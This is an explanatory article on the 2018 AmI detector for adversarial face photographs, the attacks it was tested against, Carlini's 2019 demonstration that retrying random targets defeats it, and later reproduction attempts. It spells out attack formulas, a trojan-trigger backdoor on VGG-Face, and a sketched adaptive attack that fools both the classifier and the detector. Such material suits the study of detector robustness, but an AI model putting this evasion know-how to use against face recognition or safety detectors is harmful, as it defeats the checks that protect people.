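# The 2018 paper "Attacks Meet Interpretability" and its detector for adversarial face images

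## Adversarial examples and attempts to detect them before 2018

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Purdue University, proposed AmI, a method for detecting face photographs that someone has altered slightly to make a recognition network name the wrong person. AmI amplifies the parts of the network tied to eyes, nose and mouth, and flags a photograph if the network then names a different person. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, defeated it with a simple attack.

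### How a face network names a person

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a small formula. It takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. That output is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer at once:

Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ)

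Here x is the image, Aⁱ holds the layer's weights, bⁱ holds its constants, and ReLU turns negative totals into zero. Once training has set the weights, the activations depend only on the image. A neuron whose activation is high for some images and low for others therefore tracks some feature of them, though often not one a person could name.

The AmI experiments use VGG-Face, a network that Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman built at the University of Oxford and described in *Deep Face Recognition* (2015). They trained it on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people and reported 98.95% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public benchmark. The network takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values. Its early layers apply small filters across the grid, and its later layers combine the results into a description of the whole face. The last layer gives one raw score, called a logit, for each person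 in the training set. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network predicts the person with the highest probability.

Softmax divides all the probability among the people in the training set, so VGG-Face always names one of them. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) gave it photographs of Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott, who were not in the training set. The network matched them to two unrelated people, with confidences of only 0.33 and 0.05.

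### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network misclassifies it. The network's confidence need not be low, so an operator may get no warning. Tao and colleagues give the example of a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher. The attack adds a pattern so faint that their figure magnifies the differences fifty times to make them visible. A human viewer still plainly sees Fisher, but VGG-Face identifies the person as the actor A.J. Buckley.

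That attack was targeted: the attacker picks a particular wrong answer in advance, as someone would who wanted to unlock another person's phone. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, which is enough for a person who only wants to avoid recognition. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, write the two goals as follows, where g is the network's answer, x the original image, x′ the altered one and t the chosen target:

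targeted: g(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

untargeted: g(x′) ≠ g(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

The distance Δ approximates how noticeable the change is to a human, and ε is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. Researchers commonly use three distances. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images. L∞ (written ℓ∞ in some papers) is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L∞ bound of 0.01 lets an attacker change every pixel, but each by at most 0.01.

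Most attacks use the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would push the network toward a mistake. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. It moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction, in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

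J is the network's error on the correct label y, and θ stands for its weights. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the result after each one so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then both at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM's designers meant it to be fast and had not tried to find the smallest change that works. Their own three attacks do try. The L2 version, which produced the false A.J. Buckley, uses gradient descent to minimize

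‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the image close to the original. In the second, Z stands for the logits, and ℓ falls as the target's score overtakes the highest score among the other classes. The constant c balances the two terms, and κ sets the margin by which the target's score must exceed the others. When κ is zero, the altered image is only just classified as the target. A larger κ gives a "high-confidence" example, which is further from the original but tends to fool other networks more reliably. The L∞ version penalizes only pixel changes above a ceiling, which it lowers each round until no solution remains. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least, until only a few altered pixels are left.

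All of these attacks can change pixels anywhere in the image. A patch attack changes only one region, but can change it as much as the attacker likes. The attacker computes a small image and pastes it onto the photograph to steer the network's answer. The glasses attack uses a patch that a person can wear. In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass for someone else. Patches and glasses are plainly visible, so they work as disguises only if nobody finds them odd.

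### Hardening a network, or detecting bad inputs

A defender can harden the network so that it classifies adversarial examples correctly. The best-known method is adversarial training, which adds such examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. This takes a lot of computation, and its protection depends on how closely the training examples resemble those an attacker will use. The alternative is a detector, which leaves the network unchanged and tries to flag adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues argue that flagging is useful in its own right. For example, a drone that detects a suspicious image can return to base, and an online service can cut off a client when it detects the client's failed attacks.

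Their own detector, feature squeezing, became the baseline that Tao and colleagues set out to beat. It starts from the idea that images carry far more detail than a network needs, and that attackers hide their changes in the surplus. The detector therefore simplifies the image, runs the network on both versions, and compares the two lists of probabilities:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

In this formula, g stands for the full list of probabilities. The score runs from 0, when the lists agree exactly, to 2, when the network is certain of one class before squeezing and certain of another afterward. One way to squeeze an image is to reduce the number of color levels. With handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues rounded every pixel to pure black or pure white, which erases a change of 0.3 to any pixel that was originally nearly black or nearly white. They also smoothed images, for example by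 replacing each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes isolated altered pixels. The combined detector takes the highest score from several squeezers and flags the image if that score exceeds a threshold, which they set so that it would flag no more than 5% of ordinary training images.

Against eleven attacks, the combined detector had a detection rate of 98% on MNIST, a collection of small grayscale digits, and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of color photographs. False positive rates were 4% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 the detector flagged only 21% of successful FGSM examples and 55% of BIM examples, though these were among the oldest and crudest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that the larger changes made by FGSM and BIM survive squeezing.

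All of those figures also came from attacks that ignored the squeezing. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested an attack that took it into account. They searched for images that the network misclassifies in the same way before and after squeezing, which keeps the score low, and concluded that feature squeezing was not an effective defense. Xu and colleagues reran the attack on their own MNIST detector, which had a much stricter threshold. It succeeded in 68% of untargeted attempts, but many of the resulting images looked obviously wrong, and when no pixel could change by more than 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. That is a fair reply for MNIST but not for color photographs, on which Xu and colleagues did not run the attack and He and colleagues had evaded the individual squeezers with changes too small to see. The best-performing detector of the time was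 therefore already in doubt when the Purdue group chose it as the detector to outperform.

### The 2017 study of ten detectors

The most thorough test of early detectors was *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which attacked ten detection schemes, taken from seven recent papers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten because those schemes had no released code. The test did not include feature squeezing.

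Carlini and Wagner first defined a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and may try. A detector that withstands an attacker who has never heard of it may still fail against one who has read its source code, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attacker it refers to. They tested three levels of knowledge. At the lowest, the attacker computes adversarial examples on the undefended network alone. Carlini later called this a defense-oblivious attack, and other researchers call the attacker a "zero-knowledge" or "static" adversary. At the middle level, the attacker knows the scheme and how its designers trained it, but has no access to the finished detector. At the highest, the attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense it faces is called an adaptive attack.

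Six of the ten detectors did much worse against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack than their designers had believed, even when the attack didn't take the detector into account. One of the six somewhat resembles AmI because it also uses activations inside the network. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues built it by attaching a second network to the classifier's inner layers and training it to recognize adversarial examples. It flagged 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the L2 attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train flagged 81% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

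Adaptive attacks got past all ten. For detectors that are themselves networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, number N + 1, that stands for "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N, and G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F gives the classifier's logits, and Z_D is positive when the detector flags the image. G gives the extra class the top score when the image is flagged and otherwise returns the classifier's answer. An attacker can then run the usual L2 attack on G, targeting any ordinary class, and a successful attack both fools the classifier and evades the detector. Evading Metzen's detector as well as fooling the classifier raised the average L2 change from 0.169 to 0.227, and the altered images remained indistinguishable from the originals.

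Some detectors had detected real differences between images, but these had little to do with adversarial examples in general. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that adversarial digits differ from ordinary ones in certain statistical components of the image. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always exactly zero until an attack changes them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

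The detector that held up best, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, switches off neurons at random over many runs and flags images on which the answers vary. The first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still flagged 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner found that their objective was poorly suited to gradient descent. They replaced it with one that averages over many randomized copies of the network, and the success rate rose to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the change needed to fool the detector and the network was about five times larger than the change needed without the defense, though still invisible. They described the detector as the only one of the ten that was not completely broken. When designers report that attacks on their defense fail, the cause may likewise be a flaw in the attack.

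Based on these cases, Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers test a new detector against strong iterative attacks, not FGSM alone, and show that an attacker who knows the defense also fails. Designers should report the detection rate together with the false positive rate, preferably at a false positive rate of 1%, because a detector can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. They should also test on more than MNIST and publish their code. Carlini and Wagner had not tested any face network, so their study could not show that a detector for faces must fail, but their recommendations described the evidence such a detector would need.

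Tao and colleagues cited the study, but only in a list of works that demonstrate attacks. They also cited the three papers by the Metzen, Feinman and Kathrin Grosse groups as earlier work on detection, but did not mention that Carlini and Wagner had broken the detectors in all three.

### The Purdue group's route into the network

The Purdue researchers had worked on attacks before they worked on detection. Three of AmI's four authors, Liu, Ma and Zhang, co-wrote *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Liu and colleagues had issued a first version as a technical report in 2017. Unlike an adversarial example, a trojan requires the attacker to alter the network itself. The altered network behaves normally unless an image carries a particular patch, called the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. In the main demonstration, the network was VGG-Face, the trigger was a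 small semi-transparent rectangle, and the chosen answer was again A.J. Buckley.

Liu and colleagues treat an internal neuron as representing some feature of the input. They choose one with strong connections to the layer before it and adjust the pixels inside the patch until that neuron's activation is very high. They then retrain the later layers so that high activation of that neuron leads to the chosen identity. Across the networks they attacked, the trigger worked on about 97% of stamped inputs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 2.35 percentage points. A few neurons could therefore link a visible part of an image to an identity. Tao and colleagues later used code from Liu's team to generate the patch attacks in their tests.

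Liu and colleagues had also tried the opposite direction, starting from an arbitrary picture such as a company logo and looking for neurons whose activations changed when they stamped it on a photograph. This failed because many neurons changed a little and often none stood out. AmI depends on a similar search working for noses, eyes and mouths, which a face network is far more likely to encode than a logo. It narrows the results by also requiring that a neuron's activation hold steady when the facial part stays the same and the rest of the face changes.

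## How the 2018 detector works and what its authors reported

AmI is based on Tao and colleagues' hypothesis that the network recognizes an ordinary photograph mainly by features people can perceive, such as eye color or nose shape. They argued that an adversarial example causes a false identification through neurons that don't correspond to anything a person could name, and that the network is then only "guessing". If that is right, giving more weight to the eyes, nose and mouth and less to everything else should change a false identification but not a true one.

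They illustrated the hypothesis with the altered photograph of Isla Fisher. Her eyes, nose and mouth look the same before and after the attack, so they reasoned that the false match with A.J. Buckley cannot depend on them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because small changes in pixels can add up to large changes in a neuron several layers deeper, which is how adversarial examples work. The attack may therefore have altered the neurons that respond to Fisher's eyes along with all the others. Tao and colleagues did not compare those neurons before and after an attack. They tested the hypothesis indirectly, by building a detector based on it and measuring how well the detector worked.

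### Finding the neurons tied to eyes, nose and mouth

AmI begins with 10 ordinary photographs. An open-source toolkit called dlib traces the outlines of the facial parts, and a person labels each outline as left eye, right eye, nose or mouth. Other networks could have done the labeling, but Tao and colleagues feared that those networks' errors would obscure whether the idea worked. The labeling only has to be done once, and the same labeled photographs can be used for other face networks.

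AmI then looks for neurons tied to each part, which Tao and colleagues call attribute witnesses. Take the nose. In the step called attribute substitution, AmI pastes other people's noses onto a base photograph and runs the network on the original and the altered versions. For each neuron j it records how far the activation moves:

Δⱼ = |fⱼ(p) − fⱼ(p′)|

Here p is the base photograph and p′ is the altered one. A neuron passes if its Δ is greater than the median for its layer. Tao and colleagues say that covering the nose with a black or white rectangle, though simpler, does not work well. They think this finds neurons that respond to the presence of any nose, whereas recognizing a person depends on what that person's nose looks like.

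Substitution alone lets in too many neurons, because some of them react to almost any change in the picture. A true witness should also satisfy the reverse condition: if the neuron changes, the nose must have changed. That is hard to test directly, since an experimenter controls the photograph and not the neuron. But "if the neuron changes, the nose has changed" is logically equivalent to "if the nose has not changed, the neuron does not change", and an experimenter can test the second version by running the network forward. In attribute preservation, AmI therefore copies the base photograph's nose onto other people's faces and keeps the neurons that move no more than the median. The witnesses in a layer are the neurons that pass both tests:

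S = { j : Δⱼ > median, with the nose replaced }

P = { j : Δⱼ ≤ median, with the nose kept and the rest of the face replaced }

witnesses = S ∩ P

A majority vote over the 10 photographs settles which neurons qualify.

The logical equivalence is exact, but the median only roughly approximates "does not change". About half the neurons in every layer pass each test, however much they change, so a neuron can pass the preservation test despite changing a good deal if other neurons in its layer change more.

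Tao and colleagues examined 13,888 neurons in VGG-Face, counting each filter of a convolutional layer as one neuron, and about 2% passed both tests. Their counts add up to 72 witnesses for the left eye, 58 for the right eye, 72 for the nose and 104 for the mouth, with some overlap. If the two tests were unrelated, about a quarter of each layer would pass both. Probably most neurons that react strongly to a new nose also react strongly to a new face, so the preservation test removes them. Most of the witnesses are in the middle layers. The last two layers examined hold 8,192 neurons and at most four witnesses.

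### The attribute-steered model

AmI next makes a second copy of the network with the same weights. As a photograph passes through this copy, AmI adjusts the activations layer by layer, without retraining. Tao and colleagues call the result the attribute-steered model.

Weakening applies to neurons that are not witnesses, if their activation v is above the average for the witnesses in the same layer:

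v′ = e^(−(v − μ)/(α·σ)) · v

In this formula, μ is the mean of the witnesses' activations, σ is their standard deviation, and α is 100. Larger activations lose a larger share of their value, but the loss is small because α is so large. A neuron ten standard deviations above the mean keeps 90% of its activation, and it would have to be about 69 standard deviations above the mean to lose half.

Strengthening applies to every witness:

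v′ = ε·v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(β·σ))) · v

Tao and colleagues set ε to 1.15 and β to 60. They do not define "min", which is presumably the lowest witness activation in the layer. The formula multiplies each witness by at least 1.15 and by less than 2.15, and a lower β makes the multiplier rise faster with the activation. If min is 0, σ is 1 and a witness has an activation of 10, the multiplier at β = 60 is 1.15 + 1 − e^(−10/60), or about 1.30. At β = 5 it is 1.15 + 1 − e^(−10/5), or about 2.01. Tao and colleagues chose ε and β using 100 ordinary photographs kept out of the test set, so they needed no adversarial examples for tuning. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, disputed that a β of 60 gives the published results.

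AmI also applies what Tao and colleagues call an "attribute conserving transformation". The output of a pooling layer is a set of small grids, one per filter. For the filters that are not witnesses, AmI trims the edges of the grid and stretches what remains back to full size. In the layer pool3, for example, a grid of 28 by 28 values becomes 24 by 24 and then 28 by 28 again. This is meant to corrupt the fine patterns the attack relies on while preserving identification based on eyes, nose and mouth. Tao and colleagues count this step as part of weakening and did not test it separately.

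AmI runs both networks on a photograph and flags it if they classify it as different people. Unlike feature squeezing, AmI has no threshold to raise, so an operator who wanted fewer false alarms would have to change α, β or ε.

### Whether the witnesses track facial parts

Tao and colleagues tested the witnesses before they tested the detector. For each facial part, they trained a small classifier to detect whether the part was present in a photograph, using only the activations of that part's witnesses. They trained it on 2,000 photographs, half with the part and half without, and tested it on 400 others. The test photographs came from VGG-Face's own dataset and from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). For comparison, they also trained classifiers on all 4,096 activations of fc7, the layer just before the identity scores, which other researchers had treated as an abstract description of a face.

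| Part | VGG-Face photos, witnesses | VGG-Face photos, fc7 | LFW photos, witnesses | LFW photos, fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 94.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% |
| Right eye | 93.5% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| Nose | 98.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Mouth | 99.0% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

The witnesses scored higher in all eight comparisons, with a margin of only one point for the right eye on LFW. But this test measures whether a part is present, and Tao and colleagues had rejected the black rectangle because they did not think a network should recognize people by the presence of a nose.

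High accuracy also shows only that the activations contain the information, and the network may not use it to identify anyone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many cases of this kind. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan statistics found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. Classifiers trained on a network's activations can do well even when the network's weights are random, so the paper recommends repeating any such analysis on a randomized network. A simpler check for AmI would have been to compare the witnesses with the same number of random neurons from the same layers. fc7 is a poor substitute because it comes at the end of the network and most witnesses are in the middle. A reviewer of the AmI paper asked for accuracy figures for the neurons that pass only one of the two tests, but the published version does not give them.

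### Detection rates and false positives

For the main experiment, Tao and colleagues made 100 adversarial examples for each of seven attacks: patches, glasses, the three Carlini and Wagner attacks, FGSM and BIM. They ran each of the five targeted attacks in two settings, targeting either the first person in the network's list or the person listed after the correct one. FGSM and BIM were untargeted and had one setting each, so there were 12 detection rates in total.

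Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial images on average, compared with 55% for feature squeezing. AmI's detection rate was lowest for the glasses attack, at 85%, and at least 90% for every other attack. AmI wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs from VGG-Face's dataset, while feature squeezing wrongly flagged 23.32%. On 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity faces, the false positive rate was 8.97% for AmI and 28.43% for feature squeezing.

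AmI beat feature squeezing on both measures, so its advantage did not come from trading one kind of error for the other. Tao and colleagues suspected that squeezing removes simple features, such as color depth, that ordinary face recognition also needs. Feature squeezing may also have been poorly tuned for faces, since Xu and colleagues had aimed for a false positive rate of no more than 5%.

A false positive rate near 10% is high for a working system. If one photograph in a thousand were adversarial, AmI would raise about 105 false alarms for each attack it caught. The 94% detection rate applies only to attackers who take no account of AmI, because all the adversarial examples came from attacks on the original network alone.

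### Interpretable neurons, or any disturbance?

Tao and colleagues also ran reduced versions of AmI to justify its design. The averages below are over the same 12 detection rates.

| Version | False positives | Patch attacks | Glasses attacks | Average detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 9.91% | 97%, 98% | 85%, 85% | 94% |
| Substitution test only | 20.41% | 96%, 98% | 97%, 97% | 95% |
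| Preservation test only | 30.61% | 89%, 96% | 69%, 75% | 90% |
| Weakening only | 7.87% | 94%, 97% | 71%, 76% | 89% |
| Strengthening only | 2.33% | 8%, 19% | 16%, 19% | 58% |
| Without nose witnesses | 27.41% | 97%, 99% | 78%, 84% | 93% |

The substitution test alone detects attacks as well as the full method does, and it does better on glasses. Its formula selects roughly half of the neurons in each layer, while the full method uses a carefully chosen 2% of the network. Using the larger, loosely chosen set doubles the false positives but doesn't reduce detection, so the choice of neurons seems to matter mostly for avoiding false positives on ordinary photographs.

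Strengthening is the step that uses the witnesses most directly. On its own, it fails badly against patches and glasses and catches fewer than half of the FGSM and BIM examples, but it catches between 90% and 100% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's L0 and L2 attacks. Those attacks search for the smallest change that works, so the network probably only just classifies many of their examples as the wrong person, and a slight disturbance of any kind can change its answer. A patch can push the network's output much further toward the wrong identity.

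Weakening alone gives 89% detection. Adding the strengthening step raises detection by about five percentage points, with the largest gains on glasses, and raises the false positive rate by two points. Because the weakening formula changes most activations very little, much of that 89% may come from trimming and stretching the grids. There is some support for this in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), which tested a defense that cut 30 random crops from an adversarial image, enlarged them and averaged the network's predictions. This gave the correct label for 40–60% of adversarial images, on a network that gets 76% of unaltered images right. The comparison is loose because that defense cropped the image itself rather than grids inside the network, but it used no information about what the image showed.

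Tao and colleagues tested AmI leaving out the witnesses for one facial part at a time. Detection fell by less than five percentage points in most cases, and they concluded that AmI is robust to the choice of witnesses. They did not comment on the false positives, which rose from 9.91% to between 18% and 27%. When AmI treated the few dozen nose witnesses like any other neurons, it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of ordinary photographs. This rise in false positives is the best evidence that the witnesses matter. It fits the idea that the network relies on such neurons to recognize people in ordinary photographs, but it does not show that adversarial examples bypass them.

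A random control would help distinguish between these explanations. One would amplify randomly chosen neurons, as many in each layer as there are witnesses, damp the rest, and run the same tests. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Ma and Ye did this. Such controls have since become routine in research on the inner workings of networks. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) disables selected components of language models and compares each selection with ten random sets of the same size.

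The nearest thing to a control is a method that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) published in the same month as the conference, in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*. They made many slightly damaged copies of a network and flagged an image if too many copies classified it differently from the original. The most effective version, which reversed the sign of the weights of randomly chosen neurons, flagged 96.4% of adversarial and other misclassified images on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of about 10% and 26%. They suggested that most adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, so even a random change to the network can change how it classifies them.

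Those figures are in the same range as AmI's and were achieved without looking for facial features such as noses. But Wang and colleagues did not test a face network, and their method needed an average of 74 damaged copies of the network per image for MNIST and 86 for CIFAR-10. A single copy would have done far worse, since with 0.5% of neurons reversed on CIFAR-10, only about a third of the copies gave a different answer on an L2 example. AmI uses one copy but disturbs far more of the network. Random disturbance can clearly expose many adversarial examples, but how much of AmI's 94% it explains is still unknown.

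### The conference reviews

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper by Tao and colleagues as a spotlight, a distinction that Carlini says went to the top 3% of submissions. The conference also published three reviews of the paper, all favorable.

Two reviewers doubted that the method would work on other tasks. A face has obvious parts, but for many kinds of image it is unclear which attributes to choose, and a poor choice might yield no useful witnesses. One of the reviewers suggested trying different sets of attributes, including simply dividing the face into upper, middle and lower regions. That would have been close to a control for whether meaningful parts work better than arbitrary ones. The published paper includes only the test that removes one part at a time.

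The other critic called it a major weakness that the method relies on eyes, nose and mouth, which are neatly separated, whereas beards and eyeglasses overlap other parts of the face and would be hard to cut out and label by hand. Tao and colleagues reply in the published version that their test images included people with beards and glasses and that AmI still detected the attacks. This answers the practical concern but leaves open whether the method could find witnesses for a beard.

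The same reviewer asked why strengthening alone does so little against patches and glasses when weakening alone works so well. If only the ratio between witnesses and other neurons matters, raising one group should have about the same effect as lowering the other. The published paper doesn't include an answer, but one possible explanation is that only weakening involves trimming and stretching the grids.

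The third reviewer mostly objected to loose wording, such as the phrase "gut-feeling" for the neurons that AmI damps, and reported low confidence because they lacked expertise in adversarial methods. None of the three reviewers asked for a threat model or for an attack designed with knowledge of AmI, and the published paper has neither. Tao and colleagues had otherwise followed much of Carlini and Wagner's advice from the year before. They used strong iterative attacks, worked with a large network, reported both false positive and detection rates, and released their code, so anyone could test AmI against an attack designed to defeat it.

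## The 2019 attack and the later attempts to reproduce the results

In February 2019, about two months after the conference, Carlini published a short note titled "Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?" Its abstract is the single word "No." He had tested AmI with the released code and found that he could defeat it without an attack designed for that purpose.

### An attack on the original network alone

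Carlini picked a wrong person at random as the target, made a high-confidence adversarial example for that target using only the original network, and ran AmI on the result. If the original network and the attribute-steered model both classified the image as the same wrong person, AmI did not flag it and the attack had succeeded. Otherwise he tried another random target. The procedure succeeded every time, after a median of 25 attempts, so he put AmI's detection rate at 0%.

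The two networks share their weights, so an image that strongly fools one may also fool the other. If the false identity leads by a wide margin, it may remain the top prediction after AmI's adjustments.

Each attempt aims at a particular person, but the attack as a whole is untargeted because the attacker accepts any wrong identity that gets past the detector. An attacker who needs to impersonate one particular person could not keep switching targets, and Carlini reported no results for that case. Five of the seven attacks that Tao and colleagues tested were targeted, so the 0% figure does not cover the type of attack they tested most.

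Carlini kept every pixel within 0.01 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. He compared this with the bound of 8 levels in most earlier work. Tao and colleagues had not stated a bound in their paper and gave him the figure of 0.01 privately. A tight bound makes an attack harder, so this choice favored AmI.

Carlini's main complaint was that the AmI paper had no threat model and made no specific claims about robustness. The paper does not specify how much an attacker may change a photograph, so he had to ask for that bound. It also does not specify whether the attacker can see AmI's verdict or how many attempts are allowed.

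Carlini's note also omits how many photographs he attacked, how large a confidence margin he used and how widely the number of attempts varied. He did publish his code, which Ma and Ye later used.

He also believed that an attack aimed at AmI itself would be much more efficient and still always succeed, but he did not build one. He said he used the weaker attack because it showed that AmI fails even against an attacker who ignores it, and because AmI's code used Caffe, a software framework he did not want to work with. He told designers of future defenses not to argue that a defense is secure just because it resists such a weak attacker.

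One way to build the stronger attack would be to extend Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack so that it fools both networks at once:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ_original(x′) + ℓ_steered(x′))

Each ℓ falls as its network scores the target higher relative to the other identities. When both are low enough, the two networks output the same wrong identity, so AmI does not flag the image. The formulas that amplify and damp neurons are mostly smooth, so an attacker should be able to compute gradients through them. Carlini and Wagner used a similar sum, over many randomized copies of a network, to break the most resistant of the ten detectors in their 2017 study.

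Carlini advised researchers to find out why attacks fail before declaring a defense effective. He asked readers and reviewers to do the same, since a failed attack may only mean that someone applied it incorrectly. This advice only partly fits the AmI paper, because Tao and colleagues' attacks did fool the original network, and AmI flagged most of the resulting images. Their mistake was to treat a high detection rate on a fixed set of images as evidence of how AmI would perform against attackers, who can keep making new ones.

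### How 94% and 0% can both be true

Tao and colleagues made a fixed set of images for each attack and counted how many AmI flagged. Carlini counted an attack as successful if any image in a series evaded detection, so a detector can flag most images and still fail completely by his measure.

Carlini did not report a success rate per attempt, but the median allows an estimate. Suppose that attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of getting past AmI. A median of 25 then means that half of all attacks have succeeded by the 25th attempt:

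(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/25) ≈ 0.027

By this inference, AmI stopped about 97.3% of attempts and let the other 2.7% through. Tao and colleagues had reported detection rates of 97% and 100% for Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, so the two papers may have measured much the same behavior. At 2.7% per attempt, an attacker has a 75% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, 94% within 100 and 99% within about 166.

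The assumptions are rough. They use a single value of p, but p probably varies widely because some faces are easier to disguise than others and some targets are easier to reach. Some of the failed attempts may also not be due to AmI, because some of Carlini's images may not have fooled the original network when AmI ran it. Ma and Ye had that problem with many images when they used his code.

Carlini pointed out that AmI's 0% detection rate on his adversarial images is lower than its 9.9% false positive rate on ordinary photographs. This comparison is unfair to AmI because he counted only adversarial images he had kept because they passed, whereas each ordinary photograph was submitted once. A person whose ordinary photograph AmI flagged could also take another one.

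### Knowledge of the detector and limits on retries

Carlini called his attack defense-oblivious, but it relies on AmI's output. The attacker ignores AmI while computing each image, then checks whether AmI flagged it before deciding whether to stop. This requires no knowledge of how AmI works. The weakest attacker in the 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner doesn't even know that a detector is in place. Such an attacker would submit the first image and, on the estimate above, would usually fail.

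So the attack is a little stronger than its label implies. It is still very weak, because an attacker can notice a rejection and try again without having read the AmI paper.

An operator might respond by limiting attempts, much as Xu and colleagues had suggested for online services. If a service locked an account after five rejected photographs, an attacker with a 2.7% chance of success per attempt would have only about a 13% chance of getting in before the lock.

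That protection disappears if the attacker has a copy of the system. Tao and colleagues published AmI's code, and the VGG-Face network it uses is free to download. An attacker can run the whole search on their own copy and submit only the image that passed, which the operator would see as a single attempt. AmI has no random component, so the operator's copy should give the same answer if it runs on the same software.

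Carlini similarly argues in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that no reasonable threat model limits an attacker to 10 or 100 steps of gradient descent. He suggests 1,000 steps as a safe starting point for a test. By comparison, 25 attempts is a small number.

A limit could still help an operator who keeps both the network and AmI's settings secret. The attacker would then have to search on a substitute system and hope the result also passed the real one. Carlini did not test this scenario.

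### The reproductions of 2023 and 2025

Qian Ma, Ziping Ye and Shagufta Mehnaz reran both the original experiments and Carlini's attack for *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, which they posted on October 13, 2023. They concluded that AmI depends heavily on its settings and that, with different settings, it could still detect Carlini's attack. Ma withdrew the paper on October 22, and the public listing gives no reason.

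Ma and Ye published a revised study in 2025. They used the released code and data in Caffe but could not reproduce the published detection rates with β at its published value of 60. They then lowered β separately for each attack until the rates matched. In the table, "first" and "next" are the two choices of target from the original tests.

| Attack | Published by Tao and colleagues | Ma and Ye, β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
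|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

An operator could not tune AmI this way, because choosing between 8 and 19 requires knowing in advance which attack will be used. Ma and Ye also give no false positive rates for the tuned values, so readers cannot tell whether the higher detection rates came with more false positives.

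They inferred that Tao and colleagues had obtained their results by adjusting β without saying so. The table is weak evidence for that, because anyone who adjusts a setting until a result matches will usually find a value that works, regardless of how the original researchers got their result. Tao and colleagues reported only one value of β, 60.

Ma and Ye's results also suggest that β is not the whole explanation. β affects only the strengthening of witness neurons. In the published tests, weakening alone caught nearly all patch attacks, while strengthening alone caught 8% and 19%. Ma and Ye's rates for the complete detector, 19% and 40%, are much closer to the rates for strengthening alone. The weakening step probably did much less in their run than in the original one. Lowering β would then have compensated by disturbing the network in another way. Ma and Ye did not run the two steps separately,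 which would have tested this.

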